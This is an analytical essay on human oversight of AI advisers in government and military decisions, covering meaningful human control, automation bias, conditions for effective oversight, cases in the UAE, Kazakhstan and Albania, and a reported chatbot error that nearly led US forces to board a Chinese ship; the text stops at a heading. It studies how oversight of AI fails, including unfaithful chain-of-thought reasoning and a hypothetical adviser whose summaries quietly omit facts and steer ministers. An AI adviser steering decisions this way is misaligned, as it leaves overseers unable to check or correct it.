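# Transparency, Human Sign-off and Accountability as Safeguards on AI Advisers in High-Stakes Decisions

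## What the three safeguards are meant to do

An AI adviser is an AI system that gives analysis, forecasts, options or recommendations to people with the authority to decide. Governments, armed forces and other public bodies use these systems for collective decisions, which a group or institution makes on behalf of many people. Three safeguards are meant to keep the advisers under human control. Transparency lets people see where the advice comes from, human sign-off requires a person to approve the decision, and accountability means that someone must answer for the result.

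A cabinet might meet to discuss a fuel subsidy, using a paper that contains an AI system's recommendation to cut the subsidy in two stages and its forecast of the effect on prices and public order. The ministers can approve the paper, reject it or send it back, and whatever they approve binds the whole country. A military command staff can be in the same position with less time to decide, when an officer must approve or reject each possible target on a list.

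The AI system does not act by itself in either setting. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by what people still have to do. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and attack a target without further human action. A decision-support system gives advice, which people can still accept, revise or reject.

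That line is less clear in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely this heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone. Part of the difficulty is that a recommendation depends on earlier choices. Before the subsidy paper reached the cabinet, the system had already determined which data mattered and which options to leave out, so the ministers vote only on the options that remain.

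### Three claims about cause and effect

Transparency is meant to let people find errors before they act on them. Human sign-off, the rule that a named person must approve a recommendation before anyone carries it out, is meant to give someone the power to stop it. Accountability, a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences, is meant to give that person a reason to use the power. Any of these safeguards can fail to work as intended in a given case, and they depend on each other. To block a decision based on a wrong figure, for example, a minister must both know that the figure is wrong and have the power to veto the decision.

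Sign-off puts a person in the loop, which means that the person must approve each action. A person on the loop watches the system and can intervene. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, because the action then goes ahead only if the person is on the loop.

Transparency is a looser term, with at least three meanings. It can mean provenance, the record of where a claim came from, including which sources and AI tools produced it. It can also mean the reasoning behind the claim. Many language models write intermediate reasoning text, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and a reader may take this text for an account of how the model reached its answer. Whether the text is accurate depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Transparency can also mean a record of how an organisation used the output,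 including when it entered the file, who checked it, against what, and for how long. A cabinet can easily have one of these without the others. The subsidy forecast might rest on a misreading of genuine statistics, or on sound reasoning from a report that does not exist. Or the sources and the reasoning might both be fine, but the paper might have bypassed the one ministry that would have objected.

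The philosopher Onora O'Neill's account of communication provides a test for all of this. As Aytac (2023) summarises it, recipients must receive a message, understand it and be able to assess it. Ministers can receive a log of four thousand retrieved documents and understand any page of it, but nobody can assess the whole log between Friday night and Monday morning.

### Meaningful human control

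Together, the safeguards should provide what the debate on autonomous weapons called "meaningful human control". Campaigners and diplomats called for such control over the use of force, without much agreement on what made it meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They observe that a person can be in the loop and control very little, for instance if their whole task is to press a button when a light comes on. They then draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

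Tracking requires that the system respond to the relevant human moral reasons and facts in a situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, the system would report children at a target if they were present and would not report them if they were absent. A system can have a good record and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but was found to rely on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An AI adviser with years of accurate forecasts may also rely on a misleading cue, and testing it on past cases will not reveal this if the cue matched the right answer in all of them.

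Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them to account for those effects. If the programmers know the system's limits well but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overrate the system, nobody meets the condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith. Tracing helps to find the responsible person after an accident, but it is meant at least as much to ensure that somebody along the chain is able and motivated to prevent one.

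People have meaningful control over a system when its outcomes respond to human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood the system. This does not guarantee a good decision. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is why the commander is guilty. The definition also doesn't specify whose reasons count, and people who disagree about that will disagree about whether a system is under control.

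Amoroso and colleagues argue that a human taking the final decision does not guarantee human control over an AI adviser. People have to detect and correct the failures that the system cannot correct itself, and time pressure, information overload and the wishes of superiors often prevent them from doing so, leaving only a "procedural façade of control". They therefore extend the condition of human control from weapons to advice. For autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed limits on how long, how widely and on what scale the systems operate. The main danger of an adviser is that it distorts what its users believe, so the extended condition concerns their judgement. Decision-makers must be able to check whether the system's account of the facts is true, form a considered opinion of its recommendation, estimate what would happen if they followed it, and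 filter the information it provides.

This is a high standard, perhaps too high if taken literally. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that organisations install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this an impossible task and thought the operator could at most judge whether the machine's decisions look acceptable. The ministers cannot rerun the subsidy forecast, but they can ask whether it is plausible, what it leaves out, and whether the treasury's own economists got a similar number. A realistic version of extended control probably consists of questions like these.

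### Trust, trustworthiness and the habit of not checking

Nobody can check everything, so people have to take some things on trust. O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that trust is needed "precisely because all guarantees are incomplete". Even when auditors check accounts, somebody has to trust the auditors. But in a 2013 talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'*, she called more trust a stupid aim and said she would rather have more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy.

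Ministers can trust something untrustworthy or distrust something trustworthy, because trust is their own attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever they rely on. REF's *O'Neill 1* quotes a passage in which O'Neill says that, to place trust well, people need some sense of others' competence, honesty and reliability "in the relevant matters". That qualification is important for AI advisers because a system that translates diplomatic cables well may be poor at predicting riots. Honesty is an awkward term for software, and faithfulness is probably the nearest equivalent.

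Much of the trust inside a government is institutional trust, which means relying on an organisation's procedures instead of checking its output oneself. For example, a minister does not recalculate the inflation figure, but sensibly relies on the statistics office's methods, reviewers and habit of publishing corrections. A minister who relies on a ministry's briefing in the same way may not know that an AI system wrote half of it and that the usual reviewers never saw that half. Trust that was reasonable under the old procedure has then carried over to a new one.

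Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss problems it has not flagged, even when contrary information is available. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among experienced radiologists as well as beginners. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the bias is most likely with systems that perform well, because it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a machine is nearly always right. Laziness is therefore not the main cause. The harm comes when the machine makes a rare error and nobody is looking for it.

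### Four conditions for effective oversight

The same article offers the most usable standard for judging whether a person can really oversee a system. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and that it is effective if and only if the person overseeing the system meets four conditions. These conditions match the safeguards fairly closely, although the article does not pair them.

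| Condition | What the person needs | Safeguard that should supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to intervene that really changes the outcome | Human sign-off |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of the step that would avert it | Transparency |
| Self-control | The ability to choose any available course and follow it through | None directly |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce risk, as the role demands | Accountability |

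"Pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that everyone ignores by default, do not count as causal power. They are common in public administration. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. In Poland, advisers at job centres could formally override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

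Epistemic access requires a person to know enough to see the risk and what would avert it, but not to know everything. Power and knowledge also seem to affect each other, at least in people's own perception. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured what people felt, so it does not show that participants without a choice would have missed more errors. Still, officials who believe their signature makes no difference have little reason to read the file.

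In the examples, people lose self-control mostly because of their working conditions, not their character. They are exhausted, or the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accordingly links self-control to stimulating tasks and to the overseer's autonomy. None of the three safeguards aims at it directly, although Sterz and colleagues suspect that people who expect to explain themselves will stay more attentive. A cabinet that reaches the subsidy paper as item 34, at eleven at night, may approve it without scrutiny even if it has the power and information to challenge it.

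An overseer can lack fitting intentions without malice. The person overseeing an AI adviser is often the one who wants the decision, which the article treats as a conflict of roles. A minister who has promised to cut spending is badly placed to look for errors in a forecast that favours the cut. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre that ran experiments with 1,400 participants. Professionals in hiring and lending were no more inclined to follow a fair AI system than an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Accountability is supposed to correct this, but it can make things worse. If overseers have to file a report when they override the system but not when they agree with it, some will stop overriding it.

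All four conditions are matters of degree, and the paper deliberately sets no general threshold. A standard that is high enough for a university admissions tool is too low for a list of targets. Each case that follows, from a cabinet's routine business to a missile crew with a few seconds to decide, tests the four conditions: whether the people in charge could change the outcome, what they knew, whether they were in a state to act on it, and whether they wanted to.

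### Inherent and chosen time pressure

A lack of time can undermine several of the conditions at once. A few seconds are not enough to understand a warning, and if there is not even time to press the button, the person also loses the power to stop the system. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two causes of this shortage. Inherent time pressure comes from events. For example, a nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and no government can extend that time. "Induced" time pressure comes from a decision to act fast.

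Their example of chosen pressure is the Israeli military's alleged use of AI systems to find bombing targets in Gaza after October 2023. It relies on reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on anonymous sources. These sources said that automation increased the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. According to the same reporting, the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Checking a target's sex cannot reveal that the system has marked the wrong man, so the sign-off could catch only a small part of those errors. O'Neill, who wrote that "perverse incentives are real incentives," had described the same mechanism two decades earlier in hospitals and schools,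 where staff learned to improve the measured results at the expense of the work.

Inherent and chosen time pressure call for different remedies. People can only prepare for inherent pressure, by deciding beforehand what counts as confirmation and what to do without it. When the pressure is chosen, whoever set the deadline can allow more time. In practice the boundary is open to dispute, because armed forces that fear a faster enemy come to see their own haste as unavoidable. The pressure on most cabinet business is more clearly chosen. A fuel subsidy can usually wait a week, so if ministers have only ten minutes to discuss it, whoever set the agenda chose to limit the time.

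## An AI adviser in government: the United Arab Emirates Cabinet

On 2 September 2026, ministers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) approved the Cabinet AI Advisor, a system of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and laws and make recommendations on them. WAM (2026), the state news agency, reported that the assistants assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject before the Cabinet, relate it to national priorities and practice abroad, and base their recommendations on "an approved set of inputs and sources". According to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, the system also links new topics to past Cabinet decisions, gives a final recommendation on each subject and monitors what happens after the decision. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) reported the launch and the start of use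 together and did not mention a trial period.

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said the government wanted "faster and more accurate decisions". The government mostly chose this time pressure itself, since little on that day's agenda was urgent. The Cabinet also approved an ecotourism policy, a school curriculum on AI and rules for autonomous vehicles.

At the same meeting the Cabinet separately approved a system for issuing its decisions, with support from the Cabinet AI Advisor and other agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks of several steps by itself. WAM's report covers this in one sentence, which mentions a "governed framework", continuity of work and speed. Perhaps the system only drafts and publishes the formal text of decisions that ministers have already taken. But it might also send proposals to ministers for approval between meetings, in which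 case some decisions could pass without discussion. WAM did not report which the Cabinet intended, or whether a decision waits for a minister's approval (ministers "in the loop") or takes effect unless a minister objects (ministers "on the loop").

The adviser is part of a larger programme. In April 2026 the government set out to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap* reports that Sheikh Mohammed described AI at the time as an executive partner in government operations, which sounds like a larger role than advising. In November, WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reported that the Cabinet had approved a strategy for this change and FedAI, a shared platform where federal bodies develop and run agentic systems. FedAI lets AI manage government processes "with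 little human intervention", according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). The partners include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Cohere and the Emirati company G42, according to Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. حكومة الإمارات تعلن الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة*. It is unclear whether the Cabinet AI Advisor runs on FedAI. If it does, ministries may write their proposals with the same few models that assess those proposals for the Cabinet.

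### One proposal from agenda to follow-up

No example of the adviser's work has been published, so this one is hypothetical. Suppose a ministry wants to charge farms for the groundwater they pump and submits a 90-page proposal. It goes first to the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which was given its present name in April 2026. The council reviews policies and laws from federal entities and sends its recommendations to the Cabinet (WAM, 2026). The Cabinet AI Advisor serves both the council and the Cabinet, so the proposal would appear to pass two reviews, but both may rest on the same analysis.

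The adviser has no vote at either stage, but it starts to influence the decision when it writes the summary. Nine pages of the proposal concern small farms whose wells have no meters. The two-page summary reduces these pages to "some practical difficulties on smaller holdings". The phrase is accurate, but a minister who reads only the summary has no reason to ask about the wells.

The summary includes a forecast that the charge will cut water use by 15%. This figure depends on how farmers respond to prices, and the studies among the approved sources may all come from countries where every well has a meter. If so, a minister would have to ask what the forecast assumes about farmers to find out that the assumption does not fit the UAE.

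Ministers then read three options: a full charge at once, a charge phased in over three years, or no change. The list doesn't include paying farmers to grow crops that need less water. A minister can still suggest this, but would have to argue for it without an impact assessment, which the other three options have.

The adviser recommends the phased charge. This is its most visible influence and perhaps the least worrying, because ministers know they are looking at a recommendation. Still, it makes agreement easier than disagreement, because only a minister who disagrees has to prepare an argument and defend it in front of colleagues and the prime minister. AI systems can also argue persuasively for wrong answers.

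The ministers' role ends when they approve the phased charge. If the new issuing system drafts the decree, it has to define "farm", and that definition determines who pays. The adviser then monitors the results and finds that 95% of farms with meters have paid. That figure is correct, but it excludes wells without meters, whose owners may now be pumping more than before. The adviser also overlooked these wells in its forecast, and it is now measuring whether that forecast came true.

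Two years later, another ministry proposes a charge on fishing boats. The adviser links it to the groundwater decision as a precedent in which the Cabinet "considered the effects on small producers", though the Cabinet barely did. Ministers who were not there have only the record to go on and little reason to doubt it, so an omission in the first paper ends up supporting the second.

### The case for the adviser

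Human officials in cabinet offices have always shortened papers, dropped options and written minutes too. A ministry that wants its proposal approved also has a motive to play down the wells without meters. An AI adviser with no department to defend might well catch some of what the ministry left out.

Its supporters in the UAE mainly stress speed. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told a government retreat in May that slow governments "risk facing a widening capability gap" (Khaleej Times, *UAE rolls out 4 AI agents to run public services*, 2026). The November strategy aims to at least halve the time for government operations and for developing strategies, and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of government outputs by 90%. WAM did not report how the government would measure that improvement.

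The adviser's breadth seems a better argument for using it than its speed. A health minister has no staff who understand groundwater, and few ministers could get a financial, social and environmental analysis of every agenda item on their own. With the adviser, each of them can ask for one. The system's memory may be even more useful. Ministers change, and even a good secretariat can easily miss a forgotten decision from ten years ago that contradicts a new proposal. If the adviser finds one, ministers can check with little effort by reading the old decision.

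Speed is a more doubtful benefit, since some of the time saved may be time that ministers used to spend reading. If one system writes the summary, the forecast and the minutes for everyone, a single error can also reach every minister at the same time. In a human administration, several people write these documents, ministries send in rival papers, and a minister can telephone the author of a suspicious number.

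### Nine ministers and one adviser

A simple calculation shows how much that can matter. Suppose that nine ministers vote yes or no on a question that has a right answer. Each is right 70% of the time, and they judge independently, so that one minister's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), for k from 5 to 9, ≈ 0.90

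where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k ministers out of nine. The group is right about 90% of the time, well above the 70% of any member, because individual mistakes tend to be outvoted.

If all nine ministers follow the same adviser, which is right 80% of the time, the group is also right 80% of the time, because nine copies of one opinion are no more accurate than one. The group's error rate doubles from about 10% to 20%, even though each minister is right more often than before. The problem is hard to notice because each minister, looking only at their own record, has a good reason to defer to the adviser.

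This does not require all nine ministers to follow the adviser. The results below are for cases in which some do and the rest judge independently of the adviser and of each other.

| Ministers who follow the adviser | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 or more | 80% |

One or two followers help slightly, because the adviser's judgement is better than the one it replaces. Five followers are a majority, so the other four ministers' votes cannot change the result. The group does best if all nine ministers make up their own minds first and use the adviser only to settle votes of five to four. It is then right about 93% of the time, more often than the ministers or the adviser alone. A cabinet could approximate this by having ministers write down a provisional view before they read the recommendation.

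The example assumes equally able ministers, a simple majority vote and a question with a right answer. Its most generous assumption is that ministers judge independently. Real ministers read the same newspapers, use the same official statistics and may wait to hear what the prime minister thinks. If they all used to follow one ministry's briefing that was right 70% of the time, switching to an adviser that is right 80% of the time is a clear improvement.

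Following the adviser is also better when the ministers are weak judges of the question. If nine independent ministers are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right only about 73% of the time. Each would need to be right roughly 63% of the time for the majority to match the adviser. A good enough adviser is more accurate than the majority even when the ministers are better judges, but in the original example it would have to be right more than 90% of the time. That might be realistic for estimating the cost of a tax change. It is much harder to establish for riot forecasts, because there are few past cases to test the adviser on, and questions of fairness may have no agreed answer to score it against.

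If the UAE's thirty-two assistants share a model and a set of sources, they will tend to make the same errors. Agreement among all of them should then give ministers little reassurance.

### Kazakhstan's AI director and Albania's AI minister

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further than the UAE and gave an AI system a vote. In October 2025 the fund added the system, SKAI, to its board of directors as a "digital independent member". Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, said in BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) that SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven questions each. It had produced a conclusion on every question and, like the other members, had voted in favour of nearly everything.

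That makes between 18 and 42 votes, and we can learn very little from them about whether SKAI contributes its own judgement. The proposals may all have been sound, the human directors may have followed SKAI's conclusions, or SKAI may have accepted the same management papers that persuaded them. Only votes on which SKAI and the human directors disagreed could help distinguish these explanations, and there seem to have been few. The question will matter more if the fund keeps to its plans, because its chief executive expects AI to take part in 70% of management decisions within two years, according to Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда*.

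SKAI's vote has a weak basis in law. An association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment and published the answer in January 2026, which the Russian state news agency TASS covered in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. The regulator wrote that the law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors, including at state-owned companies. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility, meaning a legal duty to act in the company's interest. SKAI cannot bear either kind of responsibility. The fund runs it on its own servers, the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence owns the underlying model, and the regulator found nothing about AI in the fund's governance code. If SKAI's vote decided a bad investment, the fund, the ministry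 and the human directors could each blame the others.

Albania's AI "minister", Diella, has a grander title than the UAE Cabinet's AI adviser but less power. When Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it in September 2025, he promised that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free", as Dawn reported. He later said that the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*. A year after the appointment, the head of the public procurement agency told journalists that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026).

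Rama calls Albania "a nation of cousins", where everyone who awards a contract knows somebody who wants it. He reasonably argues that Diella, as software, has no such ties. But people build and run the software. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, operates Diella, and prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director in a case about rigged tenders. ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had misused Diella itself. Even so, an official who could rig a tender directly might also be able to rig it through Diella's data or settings, with less chance of being noticed.

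Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the presidential decrees that make Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Albania's Constitutional Court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026, leaving the decrees in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported. The court did not rule on the merits, but in its published reasons it found that Diella is a platform without legal personality and that the decrees did not make it a member of the Council of Ministers, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). The court added that using AI cannot create or transfer public powers, and that responsibility always stays with the body or official that holds the power by law. It also said institutions must be able to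 suspend a system if its data may have been compromised.

According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have examined the merits because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions.

The opposition had asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested the programmer. Under the court's ruling, the competent official remains responsible. That rule is clear, but it may not be fair or useful if the official cannot see how the system sorted the bids. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition would then not be met, because the official would be responsible without understanding what the system did.

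### What the UAE has not published

The UAE's ministers appear to keep the authority to decide, and in that respect their adviser has less formal power than SKAI. Outsiders know much less about how it works than its prominence would suggest. Confidentiality is one of its stated principles, and cabinets commonly keep their papers secret. But the government could explain the procedure without releasing a single paper. The launch coverage in WAM, The National and Khaleej Times leaves these points open:

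- which models the 32 assistants use, who supplies them, and whether the assistants share one
- who approves the inputs and sources, and whether ministers can see the list or add to it
- how the system performed on past proposals whose results the government already knows
- whether it keeps logs of its searches, drafts and discarded options, and who may read them
- whether ministers see the recommendation before or after they form a view
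- whether ministers must record why they agree or disagree with it
- whether anyone independent of the adviser checks its reports on implementation
- who can suspend the adviser, and who answers for its errors

Some of these rules may exist inside the government. The one about recording reasons would be among the easiest to introduce, provided that it applies to ministers who agree with the adviser as well as those who disagree. If every minister wrote two or three lines, the Cabinet could learn how often ministers depart from the adviser and which of them were right.

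## The false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, 2026

Unlike ministers in the UAE, US commanders apparently did not know that their analysis came from an AI system when they prepared to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that wrongly placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on the ship. An analyst had taken the claim from a chatbot. Officials found the error and called off the boarding when military aircraft were already in the air.

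CNN based its report on four unnamed sources. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, also had no immediate comment. Many outlets have repeated the story, but they drew on CNN, so their agreement does not confirm it.

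### From the manifest to the aircraft

The chain began when Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii provided intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open sources with signals intelligence (intercepted communications) from government databases and misidentified the cargo. At this point the analyst knew that the claim came from an AI system, and probably nobody else did. The analyst also had the intelligence on the manifest, and so was well placed to catch the error. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the analyst did not notice it, but TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* treats this as unclear.

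CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. A public chatbot cannot normally search classified databases, so a government system seems more likely, unless the analyst pasted secret material into a public one. Government and commercial tools may differ little in accuracy. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The analyst may have used GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that more than 1.3 million personnel used within five months. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promoted it as a way to "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse images. The analyst used AI for research and formatting, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write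 Report* notes that nobody has established whether the tool was GenAI.mil.

The analyst then had an AI system turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Officials discovered the use of AI only when they later examined the report closely, which suggests that it carried no label, or none that anyone noticed. A reader could still have called the analyst and asked which line of the manifest named the material. But the report circulated across the military, and each reader could assume that someone closer to the source had already asked.

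The commanders who received the report treated it as accurate. They could have stopped the operation at any point, but nothing they knew gave them a reason to. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, they had causal power without epistemic access. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off. These preparations probably made the claim seem more credible to anyone who joined late, since people do not expect their colleagues to launch aircraft based on an unchecked chatbot answer.

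Shortly before the planned boarding, officials examined the report more closely and learned that a chatbot had identified the cargo. As far as the public accounts show, only the analyst had known this until then.

### Why the format was convincing

According to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating reports in the standard format as reliable. Commanders need this institutional trust because they cannot reread every intercepted message themselves.

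But a report's layout is evidence of careful work only if careless work rarely has the same layout. That used to be roughly true, because writing a report took training and time. Now an AI system can put any text into that format in seconds, including another chatbot's wrong answer. Readers therefore kept trusting the format after it had stopped being good evidence of careful work.

Nobody has disclosed which checks this report passed before the analyst sent it out, but they did not stop a report that one of CNN's sources called "entirely false". *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines such products as ones that an agency has "reviewed or validated". Readers therefore had official grounds to expect better checking.

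This weakness predates AI. Discussing the case in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at Stanford University's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, said that bad intelligence officers had always left out the uncertainty in their data and had not questioned its origin. She added that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data comes from. The second use of AI, to format the report, may also have removed a warning such as "possibly", if the chatbot's first answer contained one. No one has published the text from before or after the formatting.

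### What the written rules require

US intelligence agencies have had rules against unsupported claims for years. The Belfer Center (2024) traces them to a law that drew on inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001 and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 sets five analytic standards and nine standards of analytic tradecraft. Among other things, it requires analysts to explain the uncertainty in their main judgements and to distinguish those judgements from the underlying information.

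ICD 206, the sourcing directive, requires a numbered endnote for every source that a specific judgement depends on. The endnote should cite the most original source available. Analysts must also describe anything about a source that bears on the judgement, such as its age, its accuracy or the chance that it is deceptive.

Both directives date from January 2015, according to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Neither tells analysts how to document the use of an AI tool, as the private research site Pangea Research points out. They could still have helped here, because a reader who followed an endnote to the intelligence on the manifest could have looked for the nuclear components and not found them. But endnotes list the sources without showing how the claim was drawn from them, so an analyst can correctly cite five genuine documents that a chatbot has misread.

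ICD 206 also has an exception that fits this case. When full sourcing is not feasible, for instance in a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, an agency may send out a report without it and add the sources up to 30 days later. By then the boarding would have been over. None of the accounts indicates whether anyone used this exception for the report on the ship.

A newer standard from December 2024, ICS 206-01, sets out how to cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems, according to Federal News Network. But it applies only to publicly or commercially available information and open-source intelligence, so it would not have covered the intercepted communications.

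ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains the clearest duty to disclose AI use. Agencies must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when data was "produced or substantially influenced" by the intelligence community's AI. They may omit the notice when operational or security reasons, or the protection of sources and methods, prevent it. Staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge and reject the AI's findings.

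The directive largely exempts AI that anyone can use for free, which is odd because an agency has the least control over those tools. But the exemption applies only if staff follow the applicable laws and policies, and putting classified intelligence into a public chatbot would almost certainly break them. So if ICD 505 applied to this analyst, the report probably should have carried a notice, unless one of the exceptions covered it.

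It is uncertain whether ICD 505 applied, because ODNI's directives bind the intelligence community and the analyst worked for a military command. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules defines how to verify AI-generated information before commanders act on it. ICD 505 does not fill that gap, because a recipient can receive the required notice even if no one has checked the claim.

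### A record that a commander could use

An "AI-assisted" watermark would have shown the commanders that AI was used, but not whether a chatbot had corrected the spelling or identified the cargo. A usable provenance record has to show which. The entries below are hypothetical because neither the report nor the real cargo is public.

| Part of the record | Possible entry for the ship |
|---|---|
| Claim | The cargo includes components for nuclear weapons |
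| Evidence | The relevant lines of the manifest and the intercepted messages, with links |
| AI use | The chatbot's name and version, the analyst's question and the full answer |
| Inference | No source describes the material as nuclear; the chatbot inferred it |
| Human check | Nobody has compared the answer with the manifest |
| Alternatives | Other goods that would fit the same description |

Whoever checks the claim can use all of this, but a commander would need only one sentence beside the claim: "A chatbot identified the cargo, and nobody has checked its answer."

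Most of the record would be easy to keep, because software can store the question, the answer and the documents it retrieved. ICD 206 already requires agencies to keep a record of short-lived sources for at least a year and gives a "chat session transcript" as an example. In 2015 that presumably meant a conversation between people, but the rule suits a chatbot just as well.

Readers are likely to ignore the labels if they appear on everything. Suppose that a command issues 1,000 reports a month and that analysts use AI in 900 of them, mostly for translation or formatting, including 50 whose main claim rests on a chatbot's answer. A label for any use of AI would appear on all 900, although only those 50 deserve special attention. A label for AI-generated claims would mark just the 50. But somebody has to decide which uses count, and an analyst who expects extra questions has a motive to decide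 that theirs does not. Having the software record the use automatically would be safer, although copying the text into another program could still remove the record.

The other objection is that checks take time. The Cipher Brief, which covers national security, notes that an analyst may receive machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for others to validate the sources or approve the product. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. Some of this pressure is deliberate. When Hegseth launched the Pentagon's AI strategy in January 2026, he promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers", and review by a second reader can look like one.

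This objection seems weak in the ship's case. Officials found the error shortly before the boarding, so the check was evidently short enough to fit into the preparations, and they could probably have done it before any aircraft took off. A command could let routine reports go out with only the automatic record. It could require a second person to open the sources before anyone uses force based on a claim, which would have delayed this operation only by the time it took to read a manifest.

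### Did the human check work?

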